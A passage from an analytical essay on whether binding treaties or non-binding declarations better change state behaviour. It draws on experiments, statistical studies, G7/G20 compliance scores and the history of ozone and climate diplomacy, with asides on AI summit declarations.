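In the newest of these experiments, *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) recruited 371 people in Singapore to play an online game in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, players chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned money for every unit unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. The chance of disaster was the group's total output divided by 100, then squared. The group did best if each member produced 19.2 units, but players who cared only about their own earnings would each produce 25.8.

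Some groups could make pledges after three ordinary rounds. Every three rounds, the players in these groups proposed limits on their own output, voted on the set of proposals, and decided individually whether to join.

The agreements did not lower average output, which was 23.6 units, against 23.5 in groups without agreements. They were still a success by the usual measures, since 85% of players joined and about 90% of members' output decisions stayed within the pledge. But only a third of the pledges were below the player's previous output, and the average pledge, 25.4 units, was almost exactly the selfish level.

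Del Ponte and colleagues then added an automatic fine for every unit above the limit, which critics of non-binding pledges usually ask for. Compliance rose to 98%, but average output stayed about the same, at 24.0, because players could avoid the fine by promising little or staying out. Letting players award one another reputation points did no better, even though the winner had a tree planted in their name. The pledges were weak, as critics say, but in this game the weakness came from letting players set their own limits and opt out, which the penalties did not prevent.

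Laboratory experiments may understate what diplomacy can do. Most of these players typed numbers into a computer, and Del Ponte and colleagues note some evidence that free conversation improves cooperation where bare announcements of intent usually fail. Reviews of real pledges also continue for years, which could make them more effective or let governments get used to ignoring them. In the studies that Del Ponte and colleagues survey, the effect of disapproval without a fine ranges from mildly positive to none, and fades. Other differences make cooperation harder for governments than for the students in these games. Students can see exactly what everyone contributed, whereas governments often express their pledges in terms that are hard to compare. Leaders may also lose office before they can keep a pledge, and a government that breaks one could gain a military lead.

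### Criticism from abroad

Governments also answer to voters, who might give an unenforced pledge some force. Survey experiments can test part of this by giving randomly chosen people different versions of a story. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports that Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls in scenarios where the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though each country sets its own non-binding target.

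Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked what happens when a country falls short of its pledge. In their main experiment, 2,884 American adults read about a future in which the United States joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Depending on the version, the government then passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5%, or made the full cut. Half the respondents also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table gives the share who approved of the government's conduct.

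| What the government did | No foreign criticism | Foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from other countries, a government that made a 5% cut, a fifth of what it had promised, got most of the approval it would have got for the full cut. Making the full cut added only 9 points. The gain would be about 30 points if other countries criticised the government only when it fell short. Criticism made little difference when the government did nothing, probably because most people already disapproved.

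Governments can limit the damage from foreign criticism. In a follow-up, criticism lowered approval of a 5% cut by 22 points, but by only 8 when the government apologized and promised to do more, and by 16 when it told other countries not to meddle. Republicans were less receptive to the criticism than Democrats, but their approval of the 5% cut still fell by 15 points. It made little difference whether the critics were American allies.

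These effects are probably larger than criticism would have outside a survey. Respondents read the criticism moments before giving their opinion, while many voters would never hear of it, which is why Tingley and Tomz describe their results as potential effects. Respondents' approval of a policy also may not determine how they vote. The story let them compare the 25% promised with the 5% delivered, but someone criticising a government for neglecting the Bletchley Declaration would have no such numbers.

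Neither survey varied the legal form of the promise. A direct test would be to tell half the respondents that their government had broken a treaty and the other half that it had broken a non-binding promise to do the same thing. There is reason to think that a government can lose some support at home by breaking an unenforced pledge, but estimating how much more it would lose by breaking a treaty would require that comparison.

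## Statistical studies of binding and non-binding agreements

Researchers cannot assign treaties and declarations to governments at random, so studies of real agreements compare countries that signed with countries that did not, or rely on experts' judgments of what each agreement achieved. Only a few studies have compared binding and non-binding agreements directly, and two of the most thorough reached opposite results.

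### Pollution in Europe's rivers

*Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) studies rivers that flow from one European country into another. Governments face much the same problem on all of them, because the upstream country pays to treat its sewage while much of the benefit goes downstream. The data cover 39 rivers and 43 pairs of countries. Fifteen binding and nine non-binding agreements applied to some of these rivers in some years, and other rivers had no agreement. The main analysis covers 1990 to 2007, since few agreements existed before the late 1980s.

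The measure of pollution is biological oxygen demand, the amount of dissolved oxygen that microbes use up over five days as they break down organic waste. Most of this waste comes from sewage. A fairly clean river has an oxygen demand of 1 to 2 milligrams per litre, and a fairly polluted one has more than 5.

Rivers across Europe were already getting cleaner, so comparing each river before and after its agreement would overstate the agreement's effect. Köppel and Sprinz used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change that took place in rivers without an agreement. Suppose that oxygen demand in one river falls from 6 to 3 after its countries sign, while in a river with no agreement it falls from 6 to 4 over the same years. Without the agreement, demand in the first river would presumably also have fallen to 4, so the estimated effect is a 25% reduction, from 4 to 3. This assumes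 that the two rivers would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the countries signed because they were already about to build sewage works, the estimate includes improvements that would have happened anyway.

The full model also adjusts for river flow, temperature, population, income, trade, democracy and EU membership. Its coefficient is 0.302 for binding agreements (standard error 0.089) and −0.002 for non-binding agreements (standard error 0.051). The outcome is the logarithm of oxygen demand with the sign reversed, so a positive coefficient means cleaner water. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a binding agreement reduced oxygen demand by about 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 38%. The estimate for non-binding agreements is almost exactly zero, but the interval runs from a 9% reduction to an 11% increase, so a modest benefit remains possible.

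Köppel and Sprinz then divided the agreements by content. One group had clear and demanding obligations, monitoring and a way to settle disputes, and the other scored low on these features. The table gives their estimates, converted into percentages in the same way.

| Type of agreement | Coefficient (standard error) | Reduction in oxygen demand |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, high precision and monitoring | 0.354 (0.147) | 30% |
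| Binding, low precision and monitoring | 0.182 (0.149) | 17% |
| Non-binding, high precision and monitoring | 0.129 (0.179) | 12% |
| Non-binding, low precision and monitoring | 0.037 (0.108) | 4% |

One would expect this order if legal force and content both helped, but the standard errors are too large to establish how much each contributes. In this version of the model, only the estimate for precise binding agreements is statistically significant. Those agreements all covered the Danube, so when Köppel and Sprinz leave out that river basin, they have none left to test, and none of the other three types has a significant effect. The simpler comparison is more robust, since binding agreements as a group still reduced oxygen demand by about 30% outside the Danube.

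The Danube was also the only basin where governments started with a non-binding agreement. If that agreement helped bring about a binding one, this method would credit the binding agreement with any improvement that followed. The study therefore tests whether non-binding agreements clean rivers directly, and it provides little evidence on whether they lead to binding ones.

A few of the other results are odd enough to lower confidence in the findings somewhat. EU membership appears to have either harmed water quality or had no effect on it, despite the EU's binding environmental standards. When Köppel and Sprinz added a control for sewage treatment plants, precise binding agreements appeared to make the water much dirtier. They attribute this to missing data, because adding the control eliminated nearly half their observations, and they are probably right.

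### What experts concluded about environmental rules

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, used expert judgements, whereas Köppel and Sprinz used water samples. A regime is the set of rules and institutions that states create to address a problem, such as whaling or oil spills. One of their two databases covers 23 regimes, divided into 92 parts. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently answered more than 200 questions about most of the parts, including whether the rules were legally binding, whether members complied, and how much the regime had helped with the problem.

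On a scale from −1 to 1, binding rules had an average correlation of 0.05 with compliance and −0.27 with the regime's contribution to solving the problem. Compliance was therefore at best slightly higher where rules were binding, and regimes with non-binding rules tended to do more to solve the problem. The number of rules and how much they demanded mattered more than their legal form. A combined measure of the two had a correlation of 0.40 with compliance and 0.33 with problem-solving.

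High compliance was also associated with smaller contributions to problem-solving after controlling for other factors. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that governments comply most easily with shallow commitments. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that this might also explain why binding rules did worse, if governments avoid binding themselves to demanding rules. If so, binding rules should be clearly shallower than non-binding ones, but the data support this only weakly.

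Regimes that relied on enforcement did about as well as those that relied on management, which left the older dispute between the two approaches unsettled. The role of knowledge was clearer. In the other database, the odds in favour of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 for regimes with strong institutions, a well-understood problem and no severe clash of interests between states. They were 1 to 8 for regimes with weak institutions, a poorly understood problem and a severe clash of interests. Frontier AI, with its uncertain dangers and incentives to race, looks much more like the second case.

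In *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, Young (2011) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that making an agreement legally binding does not ensure higher compliance, and that governments often accept weaker provisions in exchange for legal force. This support is only partly independent, because Young's evidence on compliance came from the same database.

### Why the two studies disagree

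Köppel and Sprinz think some earlier studies favoured soft law because those studies measured behaviour rather than the state of the environment. That may be true, but it cannot explain the conflict with the findings of Breitmeier and colleagues, who found that binding rules performed worst on problem-solving, the outcome closest to clean water.

The studies' results probably differ in part because they compared different things. Every regime in the expert database rests on a treaty, so states adopted its non-binding rules within a binding framework, often one that already had a secretariat and regular meetings. Köppel and Sprinz's river study instead classified whole agreements as binding or non-binding. It is the closer match for the AI summit declarations, which have no underlying treaty, and its results are less encouraging.

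The method of measurement could also matter. An expert who rates a regime's contribution has to imagine what would have happened without it. Experts can take account of politics that no regression includes, but they may also give a regime credit for good intentions, or judge it against its own goals, which are often more modest in a treaty. Young describes a stricter standard, which scores a regime by how far it moved conditions from where they would have been towards the best achievable outcome:

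E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

Here AP is actual performance, NR is the outcome with no regime, and CO is the collective optimum, the best result for everyone together. Suppose factories would emit 100 tonnes without a regime and 20 tonnes under the best possible one, and actually emit 80. Then E = (80 − 100) / (20 − 100) = 0.25. If the treaty required only a cut to 80 tonnes, compliance would be perfect even though E is 0.25. Researchers have to estimate both NR and CO, so those who disagree about them will reach different scores from the same emissions data.

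Selection effects can also bias the results in either direction. Treaties will look more effective than they are if governments reserve them for promises they expect to keep. But governments may also put their most ambitious targets into non-binding texts, because missing those targets has milder consequences, and experts could then rate those texts highly for ambition. Selection can even reverse the apparent result. Farrell, writing in Washington Monthly, describes research on human rights treaties, which looked harmful because worse violators were more likely to join. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the treaties on torture and on civil and political rights made no difference, while the one on discrimination against women substantially improved a wide range of women's rights.

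*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract the states most willing to comply and also constrain them once they have joined. A declaration could also do both. Evidence of selection therefore does not prove that an agreement had no effect.

The river study deserves more weight on whether a stand-alone text changes outcomes, because it used physical measurements and a comparison group. But it covers only nine non-binding agreements and one kind of pollution, which countries already knew how to clean up. Its finding of no effect for those nine agreements is weak evidence that declarations always fail.

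### Most treaties do not do well either

Critics of non-binding pledges often assume that a treaty would have worked better. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman at York University in Canada published the first statistical synthesis of research on what treaties achieve. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail for their results to be combined, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier.

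Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. Studies of the Convention on the Rights of the Child even linked it to more child labour. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, which combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, also finds a positive average effect on trade, although the estimates vary widely in size and some are negative.

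Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Hoffman's team counted a treaty as having it if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific sanction or other consequence. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion as examples. They found no such benefit from procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency. This is evidence against the idea that monitoring could make up for a declaration's lack of sanctions. It also fits the oil tanker case, where inspection worked once ports could detain a ship.

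The finding about enforcement is only a correlation. Governments probably accept sanctions more readily when they already want a treaty to work, or when only a few like-minded countries are involved. The team did find that treaties from smaller negotiating forums had larger effects, and Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiators in large forums may weaken a text to reach consensus. The New Delhi declaration on AI, with its dozens of endorsers, would fall among the large forums, whose treaties had smaller effects.

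A finding of no significant effect also does not prove that there was no effect. To combine studies on subjects as different as child labour and fishing, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is roughly the estimated effect divided by its standard error. For binding agreements in the river study, that would be 0.302 / 0.089, or 3.4. A tiny effect in a huge dataset can have the same Z-statistic as a large effect in a small one, so the synthesis is better evidence of whether treaties worked in the intended direction than of how much they achieved. An average over many treaties can also hide a few that worked very well. Young reports that in an earlier database of 37 cases, about half of the regimes changed behaviour and 35% contributed significantly to solving the problem.

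Studies that measured a treaty's effects from the date of signature found the largest effects, those that started at ratification found much smaller ones, and those that started when the treaty came into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiation, publicity and contact between officials may matter more than legal duties. If they are right, a declaration could provide a good part of a treaty's benefit, since it involves most of the same activity. Another possible explanation is that governments that intend to comply often begin early, so a study that starts years later will have missed the change, even if the prospect of a legal duty prompted it.

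### Enforcement and air pollution

Research on a single pollutant avoids some of the problems of combining very different treaties. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 is a UN treaty on nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that easily cross borders. *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?* (Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines, 2003) compared countries that ratified the protocol with those that did not, using data from 25 European countries between 1980 and 1996. It found that the protocol increased the yearly reduction in emissions by about 2.4%.

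The countries that ratified may also have been subject to other rules. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* uses the same difference-in-differences method but adds an EU directive on air pollution to the comparison. The directive reduced emissions by more than the protocol did and accounted for the protocol's apparent success. The paper proposes that the directive was more effective because the EU had the power to enforce its rules, and that governments' enthusiasm for regulation also helps explain the results.

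The paper calls the protocol "soft" because it relies on cooperation and has no strong enforcement. Both texts are legally binding, so the comparison supports enforcement over persuasion but does not test whether binding agreements work better than non-binding ones. It also illustrates an error that could easily affect research on AI. If companies in countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration turn out to be more careful, the cause might be a domestic or European law that applied at the same time.

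Even for binding treaties, the estimated effect depends on the method. Isaksen (2018) notes that several recent studies found the 1985 Helsinki Protocol had no effect on sulphur dioxide. Isaksen used new data to estimate what emissions would have been without the Helsinki and Sofia protocols and the 1991 Geneva protocol. The results suggested that the protocols had led to sizeable cuts, according to a summary from the London School of Economics, which published the paper. Economists have decades of emissions data and still have not settled whether these treaties worked. An AI declaration has no comparable measure of success, so a precise estimate of its effect is unlikely.

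### How often leaders keep summit promises

Researchers have also scored how fully leaders keep the promises in G7 and G20 summit communiqués, which are non-binding declarations much like the AI ones. In an early study, published in 1992, the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels examined economic promises from the summits of 1975 to 1989 and put average fulfilment at about a third.

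The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto reports much higher figures for recent years, with 96% for the 2023 summit in Hiroshima and 92% for the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, from its sister project, the G20 Research Group, gives 70%, close to the G20's all-time average of 71%. The researchers scored different promises by different methods, so the gap between these figures and those from 1992 is not evidence that leaders became more reliable.

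To calculate the percentages, analysts give a government +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing. They average these scores and convert the result with the formula 50 × (average + 1), so a government that only partly keeps every promise gets 50%. The United States averaged +0.50, or 75%, on the 20 Apulia promises the group assessed. A government could earn that score by keeping ten promises and partly keeping the other ten, or by keeping fifteen and breaking five.

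Compliance scores also depend on which promises are scored. The G7 Research Group's *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit* assesses 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made there. The group treats these 20 as priorities, and compliance with the rest could have been better or worse. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers actions up to 1 June 2026, less than a year after the summit, which is too soon to tell whether any cooperation will last.

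The scores do show some failures. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian, reports that average compliance with the Kananaskis promises was 75% by December 2025, 13 points lower than at the same stage after Apulia. Compliance with a promise on markets for critical minerals was only 25%. Scores also differ between members. The United Kingdom and the European Union each scored 98% for Apulia, 23 points more than the United States.

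Since 2018, G7 members have averaged 92% compliance with the AI commitments that the G7 Research Group has assessed, compared with 78% across all subjects and years and 74% on climate change, where promises are often expensive to keep. Governments may take their AI promises seriously, but leaders might equally have promised things their ministries were already doing, since every government was starting programmes in this new field. The players whom Del Ponte and colleagues studied also kept most of their pledges without changing what they did.

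Compliance scores have no comparison group, so they cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to know what each government had already planned, or what similar countries outside the G7 did over the same period.

South Africa surveyed G20 members and guests during its 2025 presidency, and the responses indicated that they saw the forum as less effective than before, according to The Citizen's *G20@20 report*, although compliance with the previous year's promises was about the same as it had always been.

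## Ozone diplomacy

A single case can show how a promise becomes a rule, which averages and compliance scores cannot. The protection of the ozone layer is probably the most admired success in environmental diplomacy, and governments used both binding and non-binding texts in the process.

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up and destroy the ozone. The table lists the main steps that followed, including a later campaign against hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products.

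| Year | Text | Legal status | Main content | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer | Non-binding | Research and monitoring | Experts from 32 countries |
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Binding | Cooperation on research, no limits on chemicals | About 20 signed at once, plus the European Community |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Binding | CFCs down 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | 24 signed at once, plus the Community |
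| 1989 | Helsinki Declaration | Non-binding | No CFCs after 2000 | About 80, plus the Community |
| 1990 | London adjustments and amendment | Binding | No CFCs after 2000, more chemicals, a fund | The protocol's parties |
| 2010 | Bangkok declaration | Non-binding | Climate-friendly replacements | About 90 |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Binding | Cuts in HFCs of 80 to 85% | All 197 parties adopted it |

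### From a research plan to binding cuts

The experts who met in Washington in 1977 divided up the research among international bodies but put no limits on CFCs. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a committee to coordinate the research. A few governments acted alone, including the United States, which banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The European Community preferred to cap its production capacity, which was well above what its factories were then making.

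When treaty talks began in 1982, each side proposed its existing policy as the global rule. They could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 was a framework convention that set aims and institutions and left specific limits to later protocols. The convention set no deadline for a protocol on CFCs, but the same conference passed a non-binding resolution that asked UNEP to continue the talks and aim for one by 1987.

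Negotiators met that deadline, but not because of the resolution alone. Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The discovery alarmed the public. However, the Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989) records that Robert Watson, an American scientist, later told the protocol's parties that the cause of the hole was still unknown during the Montreal negotiations. Apart from the hole, scientists had predicted ozone loss but not yet observed it.

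In Montreal, the United States initially sought an eventual cut of about 95%, while the Community offered little more than a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut, and developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply.

The parties also made the protocol easy to tighten. They had to review the limits starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. After a review, a two-thirds majority could deepen the cuts in a chemical the protocol already covered by adopting an "adjustment", which bound every party without new ratification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which each state had to ratify. So by 1989 the parties already had a quick legal way to turn a political promise about CFCs into a binding rule.

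### The Helsinki Declaration

The parties held their first meeting in Helsinki in May 1989, four months after the protocol came into force. By then scientists had shown that CFCs and halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, were a primary cause of the Antarctic hole. They had also found winter ozone losses of 4 to 7% since 1969 over the latitudes that include most of Europe and the United States. Watson told the meeting that the atmosphere held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine. Even if every country carried out the protocol in full, he said, the level would pass 6 within a few decades and the hole would never close.

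On the first day of the Helsinki meeting, the governments present agreed to phase out CFCs "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (1989). They made looser commitments to phase out halons "as soon as feasible" and to "seek to develop appropriate funding mechanisms" for developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/15* records that the parties only took note of the declaration, so it did not change any government's legal duties.

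Most of the important decisions came before this declaration, which limits how much credit it deserves. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. In March 1989 the European Community called for an end to CFCs by the end of the century, and President George H. W. Bush backed the same goal a day later. The 123 countries at a London conference that month generally accepted that CFCs and halons eventually had to be eliminated. A British minister told Parliament that Helsinki had endorsed the Community's call (Hansard 1989). In a speech to the delegates, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, attributed the speed of progress to new science and an alarmed public (Tolba 1989). The protocol also required a review in 1990, regardless of the outcome in Helsinki.

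Still, the declaration probably had some effect. When delegations described their own policies at the meeting, most supported cuts of at least 85%, but only some thought a complete phase-out by the end of the century was necessary. The declaration got all of them to accept the more demanding goal. It also covered governments that the protocol did not. According to the meeting's report, 31 states attended as parties and 51 as observers, including China, India and Brazil. The observers could endorse the aim and put their need for money and technology on the agenda without first accepting the protocol's limits.

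### How the promise became law

Thirteen months later, in London, the parties adjusted the protocol. They had to cut CFCs by 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, and end production and consumption by 2000, the date in the Helsinki text. A separate amendment added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that Watson had warned about in Helsinki, and created a fund for developing countries. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, but the amendment needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992.

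The specific match on both the date and the fund makes the Helsinki Declaration's influence believable. It probably sped up agreement on the date by some months, since negotiators came to London with that date largely settled and could concentrate on the intermediate cuts, the extra chemicals and the money. Without the declaration, the parties would very likely still have tightened the protocol in 1990, perhaps with a later date or a cut of less than 100%.

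Thirteen governments, including West Germany, Canada and Australia, immediately issued another declaration in London, announcing that they would phase out CFCs by 1997, three years before the new legal deadline. The list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Declaration on chlorofluorocarbons (1990)* (1990) does not include the United States, Britain, France or Japan, all major producers. In 1992 the parties moved the binding deadline for developed countries to the start of 1996. The thirteen may have helped by showing that an earlier date was practical, but there had also been more bad news about the ozone layer by then.

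### Why did ozone diplomacy work?

Science explains the timing best, and it also gave governments an unusually clear idea of what they had to do. By 1989 they were in much the same position as the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments who knew where the danger started and nearly always avoided it. Watson could tell governments that chlorine would fall below its level at the time only if they phased out all the controlled chemicals and strictly limited the two solvents. But governments had already agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs, with much less evidence, so science cannot be the whole explanation.

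The substitutes for CFCs were partly a result of the treaty, although the problem is commonly seen as easy because industry had them. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont producing about a quarter, and the same companies expected to sell the replacements at higher prices. But they had little reason to build factories for a more expensive chemical until they knew that governments would restrict the cheap one. Much of the "extensive and rapid technological development" of substitutes that governments mentioned in the Helsinki text came after 1987. The substitutes then made the later, stricter rules much easier to accept.

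American leadership also mattered, and it was partly self-interested. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol's cuts would bring the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country made them. By these estimates, cutting CFCs was not a prisoner's dilemma for a rich country, because it would gain from acting alone. Poorer countries that valued the health benefits less, or needed cheap refrigeration more, had weaker reasons to join.

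The economist Scott Barrett, who worked on the experiments above, puts more weight on trade. Members of the protocol had to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside it. Suppose, as an invented example, that giving up CFCs costs a country 2, and that being shut out of trade costs it 6 if every other country is a member, and proportionately less if fewer are. The example ignores the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, because a single small country gets nearly all of that benefit whether or not it joins. If a share m of the others have joined, staying out costs 6m, so joining is worthwhile once 6m > 2, or m > 1/3. Countries outside the protocol therefore wait while membership is below a third, but above that level each new member gives the rest a stronger reason to join.

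The trade rules thus turned a problem of free riding into one of trust, as a penalty does in the two-state race. The negotiators also agreed that the protocol would take effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it, so early members knew they would not be alone. The effect of the trade threat is hard to measure, since a threat that works is rarely carried out. It may have had less force for China and India, which had huge domestic markets and could make their own CFCs.

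China and India held out for money. At London, the parties agreed on $160 million for the fund's first three years, with another $80 million if both countries joined. China ratified in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example, a fund that paid half the cost of giving up CFCs would lower the tipping point from a third of countries to a sixth, so the fund and the trade rules strengthened each other.

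These explanations fit different stages. Self-interest can explain why rich countries made the first cuts, science why progress was fast after 1987, and the trade rules and the fund why every country eventually joined. Declarations could help with the first two stages by recording new evidence and a shared goal, but they probably could not have replaced the trade rules. A country deciding whether to join had to believe that members would close their markets to it if it stayed out, and companies had to believe that the limits would outlast the next election.

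### Would states have cut CFCs anyway?

The $1.4 trillion estimate raises the possibility that even the binding protocol did little to change what countries did. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) argues that the reductions of the late 1980s match what economists call Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing. If countries acted this way, richer ones should have cut more, because they could better afford protection, and the data showed that they did. A related working paper by Sandler and Murdoch, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reports that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explain most of the differences in cuts. On this reading, the protocol required smaller cuts than countries would have made anyway.

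The data may not be good enough to support this. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of the emissions figures were estimates used to fill gaps, and that these estimates overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP. The gap-filling could also have created the link with income. If a compiler assumes that emissions move in line with the size of an economy, the biggest economies will appear to have made the biggest cuts, whatever they actually did.

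Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the figures were the right ones to use because governments at the time were responding to them. This is a fair point about what governments believed their neighbours were doing, but it is less convincing about what each country did itself, which the study was meant to explain.

Other economists reached different conclusions with other methods. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the path of CFC emissions under cooperation with the path they would expect without it, and concluded that the protocol did have a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, tested whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding. (The second author is the same Murdoch.)

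Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right about the late 1980s, their argument covers only the easiest cuts, such as the cheap removal of CFCs from spray cans, and not the expensive work of replacing them in every refrigerator in the world. Their result also does not rule out that companies and governments cut early because they expected binding limits. It still makes the 1987 targets weaker evidence for the power of treaties than the protocol's admirers suppose. The same doubt applies to Helsinki, where the leading governments promised something they had already decided to do.

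### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use was growing quickly as CFCs and their first replacements disappeared. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the Montreal Protocol to phase them down, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal. China and India were among those opposed, partly on the grounds that HFCs were a matter for the climate treaties. (The Kyoto Protocol, which had borrowed the ozone model of a convention followed by binding targets, already covered them.)

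In 2010, about ninety parties signed a declaration in Bangkok in favour of replacements that do less harm to the climate. The declaration showed how many governments were sympathetic and may have helped to keep the subject on the agenda. It cannot have been the source of the idea of an amendment, since two formal proposals had already been submitted. It also did not persuade the main opponents, so there was no consensus.

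A different non-binding text probably had more effect. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that their governments would work together to phase down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, an approach China had previously resisted. The G20's leaders expressed support for it that September. In 2015 the protocol's parties agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016, which they adopted in Kigali that October. Chemical companies with new products to sell also favoured the amendment, so one cannot attribute China's change of position to the 2013 announcement alone.

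The Kigali Amendment gives countries different schedules for cutting HFCs. Most developed countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045, while India and several other hot countries have until 2028 to freeze use and 2047 to cut it by 85%. The protocol's fund helps poorer countries pay, and restrictions on trade with non-parties begin in 2033. A voluntary declaration could have included a target, but the holdouts wanted extra time and money, which they got by negotiating a treaty.

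The World Meteorological Organization reports that 164 parties had ratified the amendment by September 2025. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 scientific assessment estimated that carrying out the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

WMO and UNEP publish an assessment of ozone depletion every four years. In the 2022 edition, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their current policies. The organisations have released an executive summary of the next edition, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

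The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. American government scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. They calculated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, and they still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century (NOAA, 2026).

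The main threat to that forecast comes from an exemption in the protocol. The parties never restricted CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are far higher. The leak rate is about 3.6%, and use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At that rate, recovery over the middle latitudes would come about seven years later.

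Governments are still managing the regime almost forty years after Montreal, and have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 they met in Kigali again and agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on new monitoring stations or stronger measures against illegal trade. They also discussed HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, because the amount in the air does not match the emissions countries report. For now, they have encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily.

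## Climate conferences before and after Paris 2015

Within a year of the Montreal Protocol, scientists and governments began to apply the same method to climate change: a declaration, then a framework convention, then a protocol with binding limits. They had completed all three by 1997. But the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and governments eventually returned to non-binding targets, this time within a binding treaty.

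Climate change was a harder problem than ozone depletion because carbon dioxide comes from almost every power station, vehicle and steelworks, rather than from the products of a few chemical companies. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so it faces something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

| Year | Text | Legal status | Target |
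|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Toronto conference statement | Non-binding | World carbon dioxide emissions down about 20% by 2005 |
| 1989 | Noordwijk Declaration | Non-binding | Industrialised countries to stabilise emissions, by 2000 in the view of many of them |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Binding treaty, non-binding target | Developed countries to aim for 1990 levels by 2000 |
| 1995 | Berlin Mandate | Conference decision, no limits of its own | Negotiate limits for developed countries by 1997 |
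| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Binding | Developed countries at least 5% below 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–2012 |
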